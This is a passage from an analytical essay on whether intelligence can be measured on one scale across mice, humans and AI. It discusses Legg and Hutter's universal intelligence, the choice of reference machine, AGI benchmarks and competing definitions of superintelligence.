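The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so Legg and Hutter have to specify a reference machine, a universal computer on which to measure every program. Suppose a different machine has a built-in list of primes but no short instruction for repeating an action. The primes environment might now take 2 bits and the "always left" environment 5 bits. A's score falls to 0.12 and B's rises to 0.31, so B now ranks as more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

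Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the order. They point out that the change in complexity is limited, because any universal computer can imitate any other by using a translating program. If the translator is 10 bits long, no environment's complexity rises by more than 10 bits. That is negligible for a program of a million bits, but it can change a weight by a factor of 1,024, and in the example a change of 3 bits reversed the order.

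### Rigging the reference machine

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can reorder agents almost without limit. Suppose an agent always presses left first, and one environment gives 0 reward forever after that action but the maximum reward forever after any other first action. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight and divides the rest among all the others, the agent can score at most 0.001, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The resulting measure still counts as a version of universal intelligence, because every environment keeps some weight.

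The same method can put AIXI, the best possible agent on one machine, almost at the bottom on another. For any program, even one that does nothing, there is also a machine on which it scores as close to the top as anyone likes. This machine gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent acts as that program would, but gives no further reward once the agent does anything else.

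The choice of machine would not change the order if a person dominated a mouse, meaning that the person did at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another when the measure includes all computable environments. Some environment leads the person and the mouse to the first situation in which they would act differently, then gives the maximum reward forever for the mouse's choice and nothing for the person's. Which of them ranks higher therefore depends entirely on the weights given to the environments.

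Leike and Hutter say these contrived machines should count as unnatural. Their proofs show that the formula doesn't rank mice and humans until someone has chosen a machine, but they don't show that any sensible choice would put mice above humans.

That choice could bring back a bias towards humans. People would probably choose something like a familiar programming language, and people designed those languages to make arithmetic, text and pictures easy to describe. An environment that depends on arithmetic might then count as simpler than one that depends on drifting odours, which would favour humans over mice. The bias would be harder to notice than in a test of algebra problems, because nobody would have chosen the tasks directly.

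### Looking for a neutral machine

The obvious reply is to find a natural reference machine, one that is simple in some objective sense. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's own complexity, and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by having machines imitate one another at random, with short translators more likely than long ones. The natural machines would be those that come up most often in the long run, but Müller found that the frequencies never converge, so the scheme doesn't pick out any machines.

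Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. The rule may not exclude rigged machines either. One of Leike and Hutter's own examples makes it unwise to depart from a favoured program unless the expected reward for following it is less than a thousandth of the maximum. They calculated that this machine needs a translator of only about 10 bits to imitate an ordinary one.

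Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, would instead keep only environments in which an agent's actions can always still affect its reward. This excludes environments where the first move settles everything, which blocks the simplest way to rig the scores. They also require that rewards run from −1 to 1 and that an agent acting at random average 0. A score of zero then means doing no better than chance, which makes it more useful than a zero under the original formula. Someone must still weight the remaining environments, but the weights can no longer produce quite such absurd results.

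### Is simplicity the right preference?

Even with a perfectly natural machine, very simple environments would carry most of the weight. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so simplest would carry about 95 per cent of it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

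Humans and mice can both probably learn to press one button repeatedly or to alternate between two. Human advantages in language and mathematics would appear mainly in complex environments, which the formula gives almost no weight. It might therefore place humans only slightly above mice. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also note that a genius who was bad at simple things would get a low score.

One remedy, from Bill Hibbard, is to ignore every environment below some level of complexity. This would also make the choice of machine matter less. But nobody has a clear way to choose the level, and the test might become too hard for animals of low intelligence, possibly including mice.

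The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the preference for simplicity itself. They think people understand "simplicity" in very different ways, and they know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. Simple and complex things exist together, since elementary particles form galaxies and organic molecules form mammals. Simple models can be useful in machine learning because they need less computation or predict new data better, but neither advantage requires the world to be simple.

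The complaint about vagueness is only partly fair, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact for a given reference machine. The other complaint is stronger. Legg and Hutter can reply that they reward a good way of reasoning, whatever the world is like. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says yes wins the note in every round except the thirteenth, when the questioner shoots them. A dim player who says no then survives by luck, but saying yes was the more intelligent choice. This is a good argument for judging agents by what they could have known, but it doesn't show that each extra bit of complexity should halve an environment's importance.

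Weights have to shrink eventually along an infinite list of environments, but they could shrink much more slowly than this. They can't be neutral, though, because a measure that favoured no kind of environment would give every agent the same score. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all methods of solving problems do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this result only because its weights are unequal.

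### From a definition to a test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe turned the definition into what they call an anytime test, because the examiner can stop it at any point and still get a rough score. It resembles a series of video games that become harder when the player does well. The test starts with a very simple environment and a time limit of one microsecond. After each environment, the time limit increases by half and the complexity changes according to the reward:

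new complexity = old complexity × (1 + reward / 2)

An agent that earns 0.4 at complexity 10 moves up to 12, and one that earns −0.4 moves down to 8. The final score is the agent's average reward over all the environments.

Starting with a tiny time limit lets the same test suit both a fast program and a slow animal, but it also lowers the animal's score. The limit stays below one second for the first 35 environments. A person who needs a second to act would score 0 in all of them, and could average at most 0.30 after 50 environments, which take about 21 minutes. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that counts actions instead of time. The two versions can rank the same agents differently, so even with this test, someone has to decide whether speed is part of intelligence.

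anYnt, the research project that developed the test, hoped that science would one day measure apes, humans and machines in this way. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, made a first attempt with a simplified version. They tested 20 students and staff from a university department, and a standard program called Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation.

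Each test had seven environments, each a network of 3 to 9 linked cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved between the cells in repeating patterns, with Good leaving positive rewards behind it and Evil leaving negative ones. The player had to work out which was which, predict where Good would go and follow it. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols that didn't reveal which character was Evil. They had 20 moves in the smallest network and 80 in the largest.

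People averaged a reward of 0.237 and the program 0.259. A gap this small would be quite likely even if the two were equally good. Both did worse when the patterns were more complex, which is some evidence that complexity makes a task harder for very different kinds of agent.

The conditions partly favoured the program. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tried 400 combinations of settings to find one that suited it, and they could reset its memory between environments, which is impossible with people. They concluded that the test was not general enough, rather than that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person, and suspected that the environments were too simple to allow rich interaction. They wanted to give more weight to environments that reward social skills and building on earlier knowledge.

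This comes close to rejecting a test because humans didn't come first. The proposed change would probably help humans, who are particularly good at learning from one another. The researchers do have an independent reason for the change, since a test of seven small networks leaves out most of what any animal does. But it would be circular to keep changing the weights until humans came first.

### Borrowing tasks from animal research

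Other researchers use experiments designed for animals instead of trying to cover every possible environment. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a simulated arena where a program can move among seven kinds of object. Researchers can arrange these objects to reproduce classic experiments from animal psychology. A competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, was based on these tasks. Its organisers initially hid them from competitors so that nobody could train a program on them.

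*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* compares children aged 6 to 10 with the best programs from the 2019 competition on some of the same tasks. Neither group had trained extensively on these tasks, which makes the comparison fairer than most comparisons between people and rodents. The children did significantly better than the best programs, according to a later paper on *The Animal-AI Environment*, which also reports data from 59 children. Those programs are now very old, so the result is weak evidence about current AI.

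The arena avoids the problem of the reference machine because people choose the tasks openly. Many of the tasks have physical versions that a mouse could attempt, so in principle researchers could compare a mouse, a child and a program on similar problems. But the list of tasks reflects what psychologists have found interesting about animals, and researchers would still have to decide how much each task counts toward an overall score.

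### A measure anchored to humans

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a useful measure should explicitly take humans as its reference point. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Since no range of tasks is neutral, he would choose tasks that matter to people and compare machines with humans who start from similar knowledge.

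Chollet's examples suggest that human intelligence is less general than it seems. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but much worse at finding a long one. The two problems are about equally simple to describe, so they would have similar Kolmogorov complexity.

He applied this approach in ARC, a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count.

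Chollet kept the human reference point as AI improved. When a model from OpenAI reached roughly human scores on ARC in December 2024, he called the result a real breakthrough but not general intelligence, because the model still failed some puzzles that people find easy. He proposed that AI will have reached general intelligence when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The second version of ARC, from 2025, included only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

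This is a sensible way to find out what machines still lack compared with people, and the bias towards humans does no harm for that purpose. It is less suitable for comparing humans with mice. A mouse would fail almost every ARC puzzle, but that would only show that it is bad at human tasks.

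## What "as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse" could mean

Chalmers defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is "at least as far beyond the most intelligent human" as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument assumes that intelligence exists and that one system can have more of it than another.

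Those assumptions are enough for AI and AI+, which only require ranking systems by intelligence. AI++ needs at least an interval scale, on which the differences between values are meaningful. Chalmers assumes for simplicity that some measure gives every system a value, but the sizes of the gaps depend on which measure is used.

### Equal differences or equal ratios

Suppose a test gives a mouse 1 point and the most intelligent human 100. The human is 99 points ahead, so a machine equally far ahead of the human would score 199. But the human also has 100 times the mouse's score, and a machine with 100 times the human's score would have 10,000. A machine that scored 500 would therefore count as superintelligent if we compare differences, but would fall far short if we compare ratios.

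Taking logarithms turns one reading into the other, because equal ratios on the original scale become equal differences on the logarithmic one. In base 10, for example, the logarithms of 1, 100 and 10,000 are 0, 2 and 4. Both scales put every system in the same order, so knowing that order doesn't help to choose between the scales.

Each reading has an awkward consequence. If the differences are equal, a superintelligent machine never needs more than twice the human score, unless the mouse's score is negative. If the ratios are equal, the machine's required score depends on where zero is. Suppose the examiner gives everyone 10 extra points. The mouse goes from 1 to 11 and the human from 100 to 110, so the human now has only 10 times the mouse's score, and the machine needs 1,100 instead of 10,000.

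In Chalmers's argument, each machine designs a successor that is more intelligent by at least a fixed amount, and these gains add up to superintelligence. He grants that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. If a human scores 100 and successive machines score 110, 120 and 130, each machine gains 10 points. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the gains are 0.041, 0.038 and 0.035. If each new machine continues to gain 10 points, the logarithmic gains eventually fall below any fixed minimum.

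Other scales make superintelligence by equal differences impossible. Suppose we replace each score s with 1 − 1/s. The order stays the same, but the mouse now scores 0 and the human scores 0.99. A machine as far above the human as the human is above the mouse would need to score 1.98, but no score on this scale can reach 1.

One of Chalmers's repairs is to define superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation reaches that multiple. He adds that, on the measure used, that multiple must deserve to be called superintelligence. More generally, he accepts only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence.

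Intuition can rule out some scales. Few people would accept the last one, which puts a system that originally scored 2 about halfway between the mouse and the human. But we can't use intuition to choose between the original scale and its logarithm, since both put the human well above the mouse. Most people are sure that humans are much more intelligent than mice, but have no view on whether a system as far above us as we are above mice would score 199 or 10,000.

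An example from Chalmers's later reply to critics shows how loose these intuitions are. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, did in five years. That is about 158 million times as fast as the whole team. Chalmers places this being "many levels beyond us", at least as far as a human is beyond a dog, if not a mouse. Yet in his original paper, he doesn't count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. By that rule, the being might be no more intelligent than the geniuses, so the intuition seems to be about how much it gets done.

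The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be too anthropocentric to be accurate. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about. That is a good reason to track such an ability in machines, but it doesn't give us a way to score a mouse on that ability.

### What the brain measures would require

Both the mouse and the human can at least be scored on brain measures. The table applies the two readings to these measures. The human gyrification index is half the elephant's.

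| Measure | Mouse | Human | Superintelligence by equal differences | Superintelligence by equal ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 0.4 g | 1,350 g | 2.7 kg | 4.6 tonnes |
| EQ | 0.45 | 7.0 | 13.5 | About 110 |
| Brain as a share of body mass | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Gyrification index | 1.02 | About 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 75 million | 86 billion | 172 billion | 99 trillion |
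| Neurons in the cortex | 14 million | 16 billion | 32 billion | 18 trillion |

If "as far beyond us" means an equal difference, some animals already count as superintelligent on some measures. The African elephant qualifies on brain mass, folding and total neurons, and the marmoset on its brain's share of body mass. The pilot whale qualifies on cortical neurons if the disputed high count is right. EQ is the only measure in the table on which none of the animals discussed so far would qualify.

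Equal ratios set a higher standard on most measures, but the standards differ widely. The ratio for brain weight would require a brain about as heavy as a whole elephant, while the brain's share of the body would only have to reach a level below a marmoset's.

A machine has no cortex to fold, and its weight isn't comparable to body mass, because the same program can do the same things on a light computer or a heavy one. The closest thing to a neuron count might be the number of transistors, the tiny switches in a chip. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. He finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in that time.

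### The ladder from mouse to Einstein

People debating future AI often rank a mouse, a chimpanzee, an average person and Einstein in order of increasing intelligence. They agree on the order but disagree about how far apart the four are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *My Childhood Role Model* that our picture of intelligence is distorted because we deal only with other people in everyday life. The scale therefore seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He draws a much longer line, with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and the two humans very close together. Both humans have the same brain parts and differ only in what he calls "engine tweaks", while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from either of theirs.

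The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram in 2006 and said Einstein should be "way off on the right". Two people who had thought a great deal about minds therefore had opposite intuitions about the same diagram. This is a problem for Chalmers's proposal to choose a measure by how well it fits intuition.

Similarity of brain design is also hard to use as a measure of distance. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that mice have a hippocampus and a cerebellum too, so the same reasoning would put a mouse close to Einstein. Yudkowsky could answer that mouse and human brains differ much more than two human brains do, but he would still need a way to add up those differences and a reason to think the total measures intelligence.

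Katja Grace of AI Impacts looked instead at how long machines took to get from the level of weak human players to that of the best. If the village idiot and Einstein were almost equal in intelligence, we might expect machines to pass both at nearly the same time. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts chess ratings at about 800 for a beginner and 2,800 for a world champion, and computers took roughly 40 years to climb from 1,300 to 2,800. In Go they took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

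Machines crossed the range of human ability more quickly at some tasks. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that image-recognition programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person, but only three more years to match a trained one.

Grace also explains how people with very similar brains can differ so much in ability. Harmful mutations keep arising, and some impair thinking. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain may have much the same structure as a healthy one. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's argument from brain design, because a small physical difference can have a large effect on performance.

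Games can't show how large the human range is compared with the gap between humans and mice, though. A mouse can't play chess at all, so it does no better than a rock. Chess performance doesn't measure any of the differences between a rock, a mouse and a chimpanzee, which makes the human range look large by comparison. Grace acknowledges that there is no good overall measure for comparing different organisms.

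### Alexander's attempt at a reconciliation

In 2017 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to reconcile the two views in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. One of his ideas was that human brains are built for other things and play chess very inefficiently. He compared this to a child with a powerful gaming computer who can only run Minecraft on it and has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. On this view, good chess players use more of their brains' power than bad ones, who use very little. But Alexander doubted that this could explain self-driving cars. Driving relies on seeing and moving, which brains are built for, yet the cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

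He also considered that machines might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their overall performance could fall within the human range for a long time. This is an early description of what people now call a jagged profile. Alexander accepted that it happens, but was surprised that the average would land in the human range so often.

He thought the best explanation was that the range of human intelligence really is enormous. He imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The gap between Einstein and the average person is then 100 points, which is larger than the 90 points between the average person and the mouse. By ratio, the gap between the average person and the mouse is larger, because the average person scores ten times as high as the mouse and Einstein scores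 only twice as high as the average person.

Alexander ran into the same difficulty with EQ. He gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Measured as a ratio, the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is larger than the gap between chimpanzee and human (five times against three), but measured in points it is smaller (2 against 5). He wrote that he didn't know which way to think about it.

Part of this dispute may have no answer. Suppose Einstein made 100 times as many discoveries as an average physicist. We could say that he was 100 times as intelligent and that discoveries rise in proportion to intelligence. Or we could say that he was 20 points ahead and that every 10 points multiply discoveries by ten. Both descriptions predict the same number of discoveries, so we couldn't determine from his work which scale is right.

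### How AI has crossed the human range since

We can more easily observe how long AI takes to get from one human level to another. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds people to a scale that Epoch AI, a research group, helped develop to compare AI models. The original method uses results from many tests to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty. The lab entered groups of people as if they were models, using scores from earlier studies.

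| Group | Estimated capability | When the best models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Educated people from other fields | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Experts in the field | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Projected for October 2027 |

On this scale, top performers are as far above experts as experts are above average people. AI took about two and a half years to get from average to expert, much less than the decades it took in chess but far longer than a sudden leap. Yudkowsky has since accepted that he misjudged how long AI would take to get from village idiot to Einstein.

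The distances depend on the choice of tests. The lab left out 8 of 38 tests because people find them easy and machines find them hard. With those tests included, average people scored higher than experts. Missing data caused much of this, since few experts had taken the easy tests and few average people had taken the hard ones. Most groups had only two to four results each.

The lab's later version, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaces the single scale with four separate abilities. By late August 2026, AI models had passed every human group, including top performers, in scientific knowledge and reasoning. They were roughly level with educated non-experts on long practical tasks. On abstract puzzles they had probably passed average people but not experts. Only 6 per cent of the possible test results were available, and the researchers had to assume that experts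 are at least as good as non-experts at everything. Even so, the results fit Alexander's idea of uneven abilities better than the idea of progress along a single scale.

The time AI takes to cross a gap is not a steady measure of the gap's size either, because it also depends on how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on several measures around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics. A gap that took three years to cross before the speedup might take less time now, even if its size is the same.

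This record counts against the prediction that AI would jump from the village idiot to Einstein almost at once, at least for the methods companies have used so far. It doesn't show how far the village idiot or Einstein is from a mouse, because mice haven't been given these tests and the AI systems didn't become like mice before they reached human levels.

### How much growth the definition demands

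The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in 2009 and criticised it on the blog Rationally Speaking. He complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. He also wrote that intelligence is notoriously hard to measure, and that without a quantitative measure nobody could tell AI from AI+ or AI++. When people raised this after the talk, Chalmers said that the argument needed only an unspecified quantity "G". He later developed this idea into a version of the argument that does not rely on general intelligence.

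The published paper defines all three grades, which answers part of Pigliucci's complaint. He also asked for more than AI+ requires, because we only need to rank intelligences to say that a machine has passed the best human. But he was right about AI++, which has no definite meaning without a scale.

Thorstad takes the comparison to mean that machines would be orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. But he objects that the rapid growth needed to go so far beyond it would be extraordinary, and that those who predict it should provide equally extraordinary evidence. He calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years even if it doubled every two years.

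This objection is much stronger on the ratio reading. In the example with scores of 1 and 100, a machine that starts at the human level and improves by 2 per cent a year takes about 233 years to reach 10,000, but only 35 years to reach 199. Thorstad's other reasons for doubt, such as bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, don't rely on the comparison with mice.

He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. For example, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But these Elo ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its progress is linear when measured by rating but exponential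 when measured by the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's, which grows tenfold each decade.

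## Definitions of superintelligence that need no animal scale

The mouse-based definition needs a scale that includes mice. Other definitions compare machines only with people, large groups of people or other machines. They avoid some of the difficulties, but each still requires somebody to make choices.

### Better at everything

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds" human mental performance in "virtually all domains of interest".

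Both definitions rely on dominance, or something close to it, so nobody has to choose how to weight different abilities. Good's definition is especially demanding because the machine has to beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best novelist at writing novels, and no single person is both.

Someone still has to choose which tasks count. Bostrom's "domains of interest" are presumably the ones that interest people. Following an odour through the dark probably isn't one of them, so a machine could be superintelligent in his sense and still be worse than a mouse at it. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether machines will outperform people.

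It is harder to decide how finely to divide the list. Suppose a machine beats everyone at desk work and fails at all manual work. If the list has 19 kinds of desk work and one entry for manual work, the machine wins in 95 per cent of domains, which sounds like "virtually all". If the list also splits manual work into 19 trades, such as plumbing and nursing, the machine wins in only half. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that grasping things with five fingers, understanding speech and responding to people's emotions all require intelligence, which counts against a reply Good might make, that plumbing is not an intellectual activity.

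The words "far" and "greatly" also require a measure of how large the lead is within each domain. Some domains have a natural unit, such as the time taken to finish a job. Others leave no room for a large lead, since nobody can greatly outperform a person who never loses at noughts and crosses.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks "superintelligence" doesn't correspond to anything real. He accepts that the general factor g describes differences between people, but compares it to the overall score in a pentathlon. Good swimmers also tend to be good fencers, but this doesn't explain how bodies work or how to build a superathlete. Pinker adds that if superintelligence just meant a very high IQ, it would have existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person. This is a good argument against defining superintelligence by IQ, but it doesn't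 apply to Good's and Bostrom's definitions, which don't use IQ.

The computer scientist Aaronson replies in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* that people could recognise superintelligence without a strict definition. His example is a being whose understanding exceeds that of the mathematician John von Neumann by as much as von Neumann's exceeded an average person's. The example uses an average person instead of a mouse, and an average person can at least take the same tests as a genius. But it still treats two gaps in understanding as equal, so it needs an interval scale.

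### Programming instead of intelligence

Chalmers also offers a version of his argument for people who doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing. It uses two narrower capacities, G and H. G is a capacity that helps a system create others with more of the same capacity. Programming ability is a plausible example, because a good enough programmer could write a program that is better at programming. H is any ability we care about, such as solving scientific problems. The argument has two premises:

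1. People can create systems with more G than they have themselves, and an increase in a system's G always brings at least a proportionate increase in the G of the best system it can create.
2. A large enough increase in G will bring about any given level of H.

Chalmers concludes that both capacities will go far beyond human levels, unless something such as a war or a decision to stop prevents it.

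Suppose people have a programming ability (G) of 100 and can create a machine with 110. That machine is 10 per cent better at programming than its makers, so it can create one with at least 121, and so on. Scientific ability (H) may improve more slowly, so that a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G. If G grows by 10 per cent per generation, a thousandfold increase takes 73 generations.

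The second premise is the weak step because it assumes the two capacities are correlated. Machines could become much better at programming without becoming any better at making peace or treating disease. Correlations between people's abilities are little evidence that machines' abilities will be correlated, because they may come from shared causes, such as health and schooling, that machines lack. Chalmers calls the strength of the correlation an open question, although he thinks a lack of motivation is a more likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

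He replies first that the correlation only has to hold for some type of machine that people could build, not for every possible machine. His second reply is that a machine that programs brilliantly need not be a good scientist itself, as long as it can create a machine that is. This makes the premise easier to believe, but some abilities depend on slow experiments as well as good programs, so even a superb machine scientist might have to wait years for a clinical trial.

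The first premise is also problematic because "proportionate" refers to multiples, so programming ability needs a ratio scale. Such a scale is easier to provide for one skill than for intelligence as a whole. For example, programming ability could be measured by the time taken to write a program. This approach also has an advantage over Good's and Bostrom's definitions, because a machine far ahead of people in programming and science would matter even if it could not cook.

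### One machine against a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, set a much higher standard for superintelligence than outperforming the best individual. They define human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything people do or care about. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using only the technology and knowledge of 2010. A superintelligence should reliably do better than this group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

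Ten years of work by 20,000 experts adds up to 200,000 years, and the machine has at most one year to do better. The year 2010 matters because people with better computers and textbooks can solve more problems, so a machine that is superhuman by the standards of one decade may not be by those of the next. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and letting it do the work. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by limiting the experts to 2010 technology, with which they could not have built a superintelligence in ten years.

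The definition replaces "how much more intelligent" with numbers of people and years, which have proper units. But these units measure the size of the human effort, and 20,000 experts are not 20,000 times as intelligent as one. Adding people also helps more with some problems than with others. A large group can check millions of chemical compounds much faster than one chemist, but it may be no quicker than its best member at finding the one idea that a proof needs. The definition therefore sets a much higher standard for work that people can divide up.

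Nobody can assemble 20,000 experts and take away everything invented since 2010, so the comparison would have to rely on estimates of what they would have achieved. The definition also keeps the phrase "virtually all" and the problem of how to choose and divide the list of tasks.

Genewein and colleagues considered another definition that needs no fixed date, under which a machine is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to what it can do. A machine that solves 90 out of 100 problems alone and 95 with human help has not reached that level. They rejected this standard partly because it could be much harder to meet, since people may keep finding ways to contribute with the help of AI. They also feared that it would make people seem obsolete, even though people would still be needed to get results they find worthwhile from the machine.

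### An educated adult as the standard

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the range and level of mental abilities of a well-educated human adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which researchers developed from more than a century of tests on people. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow skills below those.

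The researchers chose ten broad areas and gave each a weight of 10 per cent. They adapted tests designed for people and scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Area (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
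| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the table shows how the method works and what it leaves out. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the human theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, including smell. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. That is reasonable for a program without a body, but it removes the area in which a mouse would do best.

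The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult in every area. GPT-5 has full marks for mathematics, so a later model that proves new theorems can score no higher there. Great strength in one area therefore can't make up for weakness in another. This cap suits a definition of human level, but the score can't measure how far a machine exceeds that level.

The choice of average can greatly change the result. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the total scores with several averages, some of which penalise uneven abilities more than others. An ordinary average gives GPT-5 about 2.1 times GPT-4's score. Averaging the square roots of the scores and squaring the result gives GPT-5 49 per cent and GPT-4 15 per cent, a ratio of about 3.2. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Both models therefore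 score zero, because neither could store long-term memories.

Some researchers prefer a geometric mean. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) uses a weighted one to combine ten quite different measures, including autonomy, control of a body and economic output. A model with no body could score very low on this scale, though it would lose no points for that on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

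*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological theory existed long before anyone used it to judge AI, but that the choice of weights and the adaptation of the tests came later. The theory's age is an advantage because nobody designed it to make machines look good or bad. But its categories describe which abilities go together in people, and those abilities may not go together the same way in machines.

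### Jagged profiles

Two results from November 2026 show how uneven machine abilities can be. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), Andreas Maier describes an AI-generated proof about multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows. Decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI's AI proved that it is exactly 2.25. For tables with 10,000 rows, an exponent of 2.25 reduces the school method's trillion steps to about a billion, ignoring constant factors.

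In the same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid through ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A different model may have produced the proof, so the two results are better evidence about the state of AI than about any one system. The robot test may also be an unfair comparison with people. Most adults control their own bodies very reliably, but they might do badly if they had to steer a simulated body by writing instructions.

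With abilities this uneven, how much the robot's failures matter depends on the definition. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, neither the failures nor the proof would affect its score. Genewein and colleagues' definition covers practically every human activity, so the failures would count against superintelligence. They expect the first human-level AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because its strongest abilities will be far above the human median by the time its weakest reach it.

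If a definition of superintelligence requires a machine to outperform humans at almost everything, the machine's weakest abilities determine when it qualifies. A machine that outperformed every mathematician and programmer might not qualify for years because it was clumsy. Meeting such a definition is therefore a poor warning sign, because the machine could change the world long before then.

### Can general intelligence be one number?

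Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat jagged profiles as a reason to give up on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general if it works for more goals in more environments. There are a great many goals and environments, and no principled way to divide them up or weight them. Someone could choose weights and calculate an intelligence of 3.56, but a different and equally plausible formula would give a very different number. The recalculated scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 are an example.

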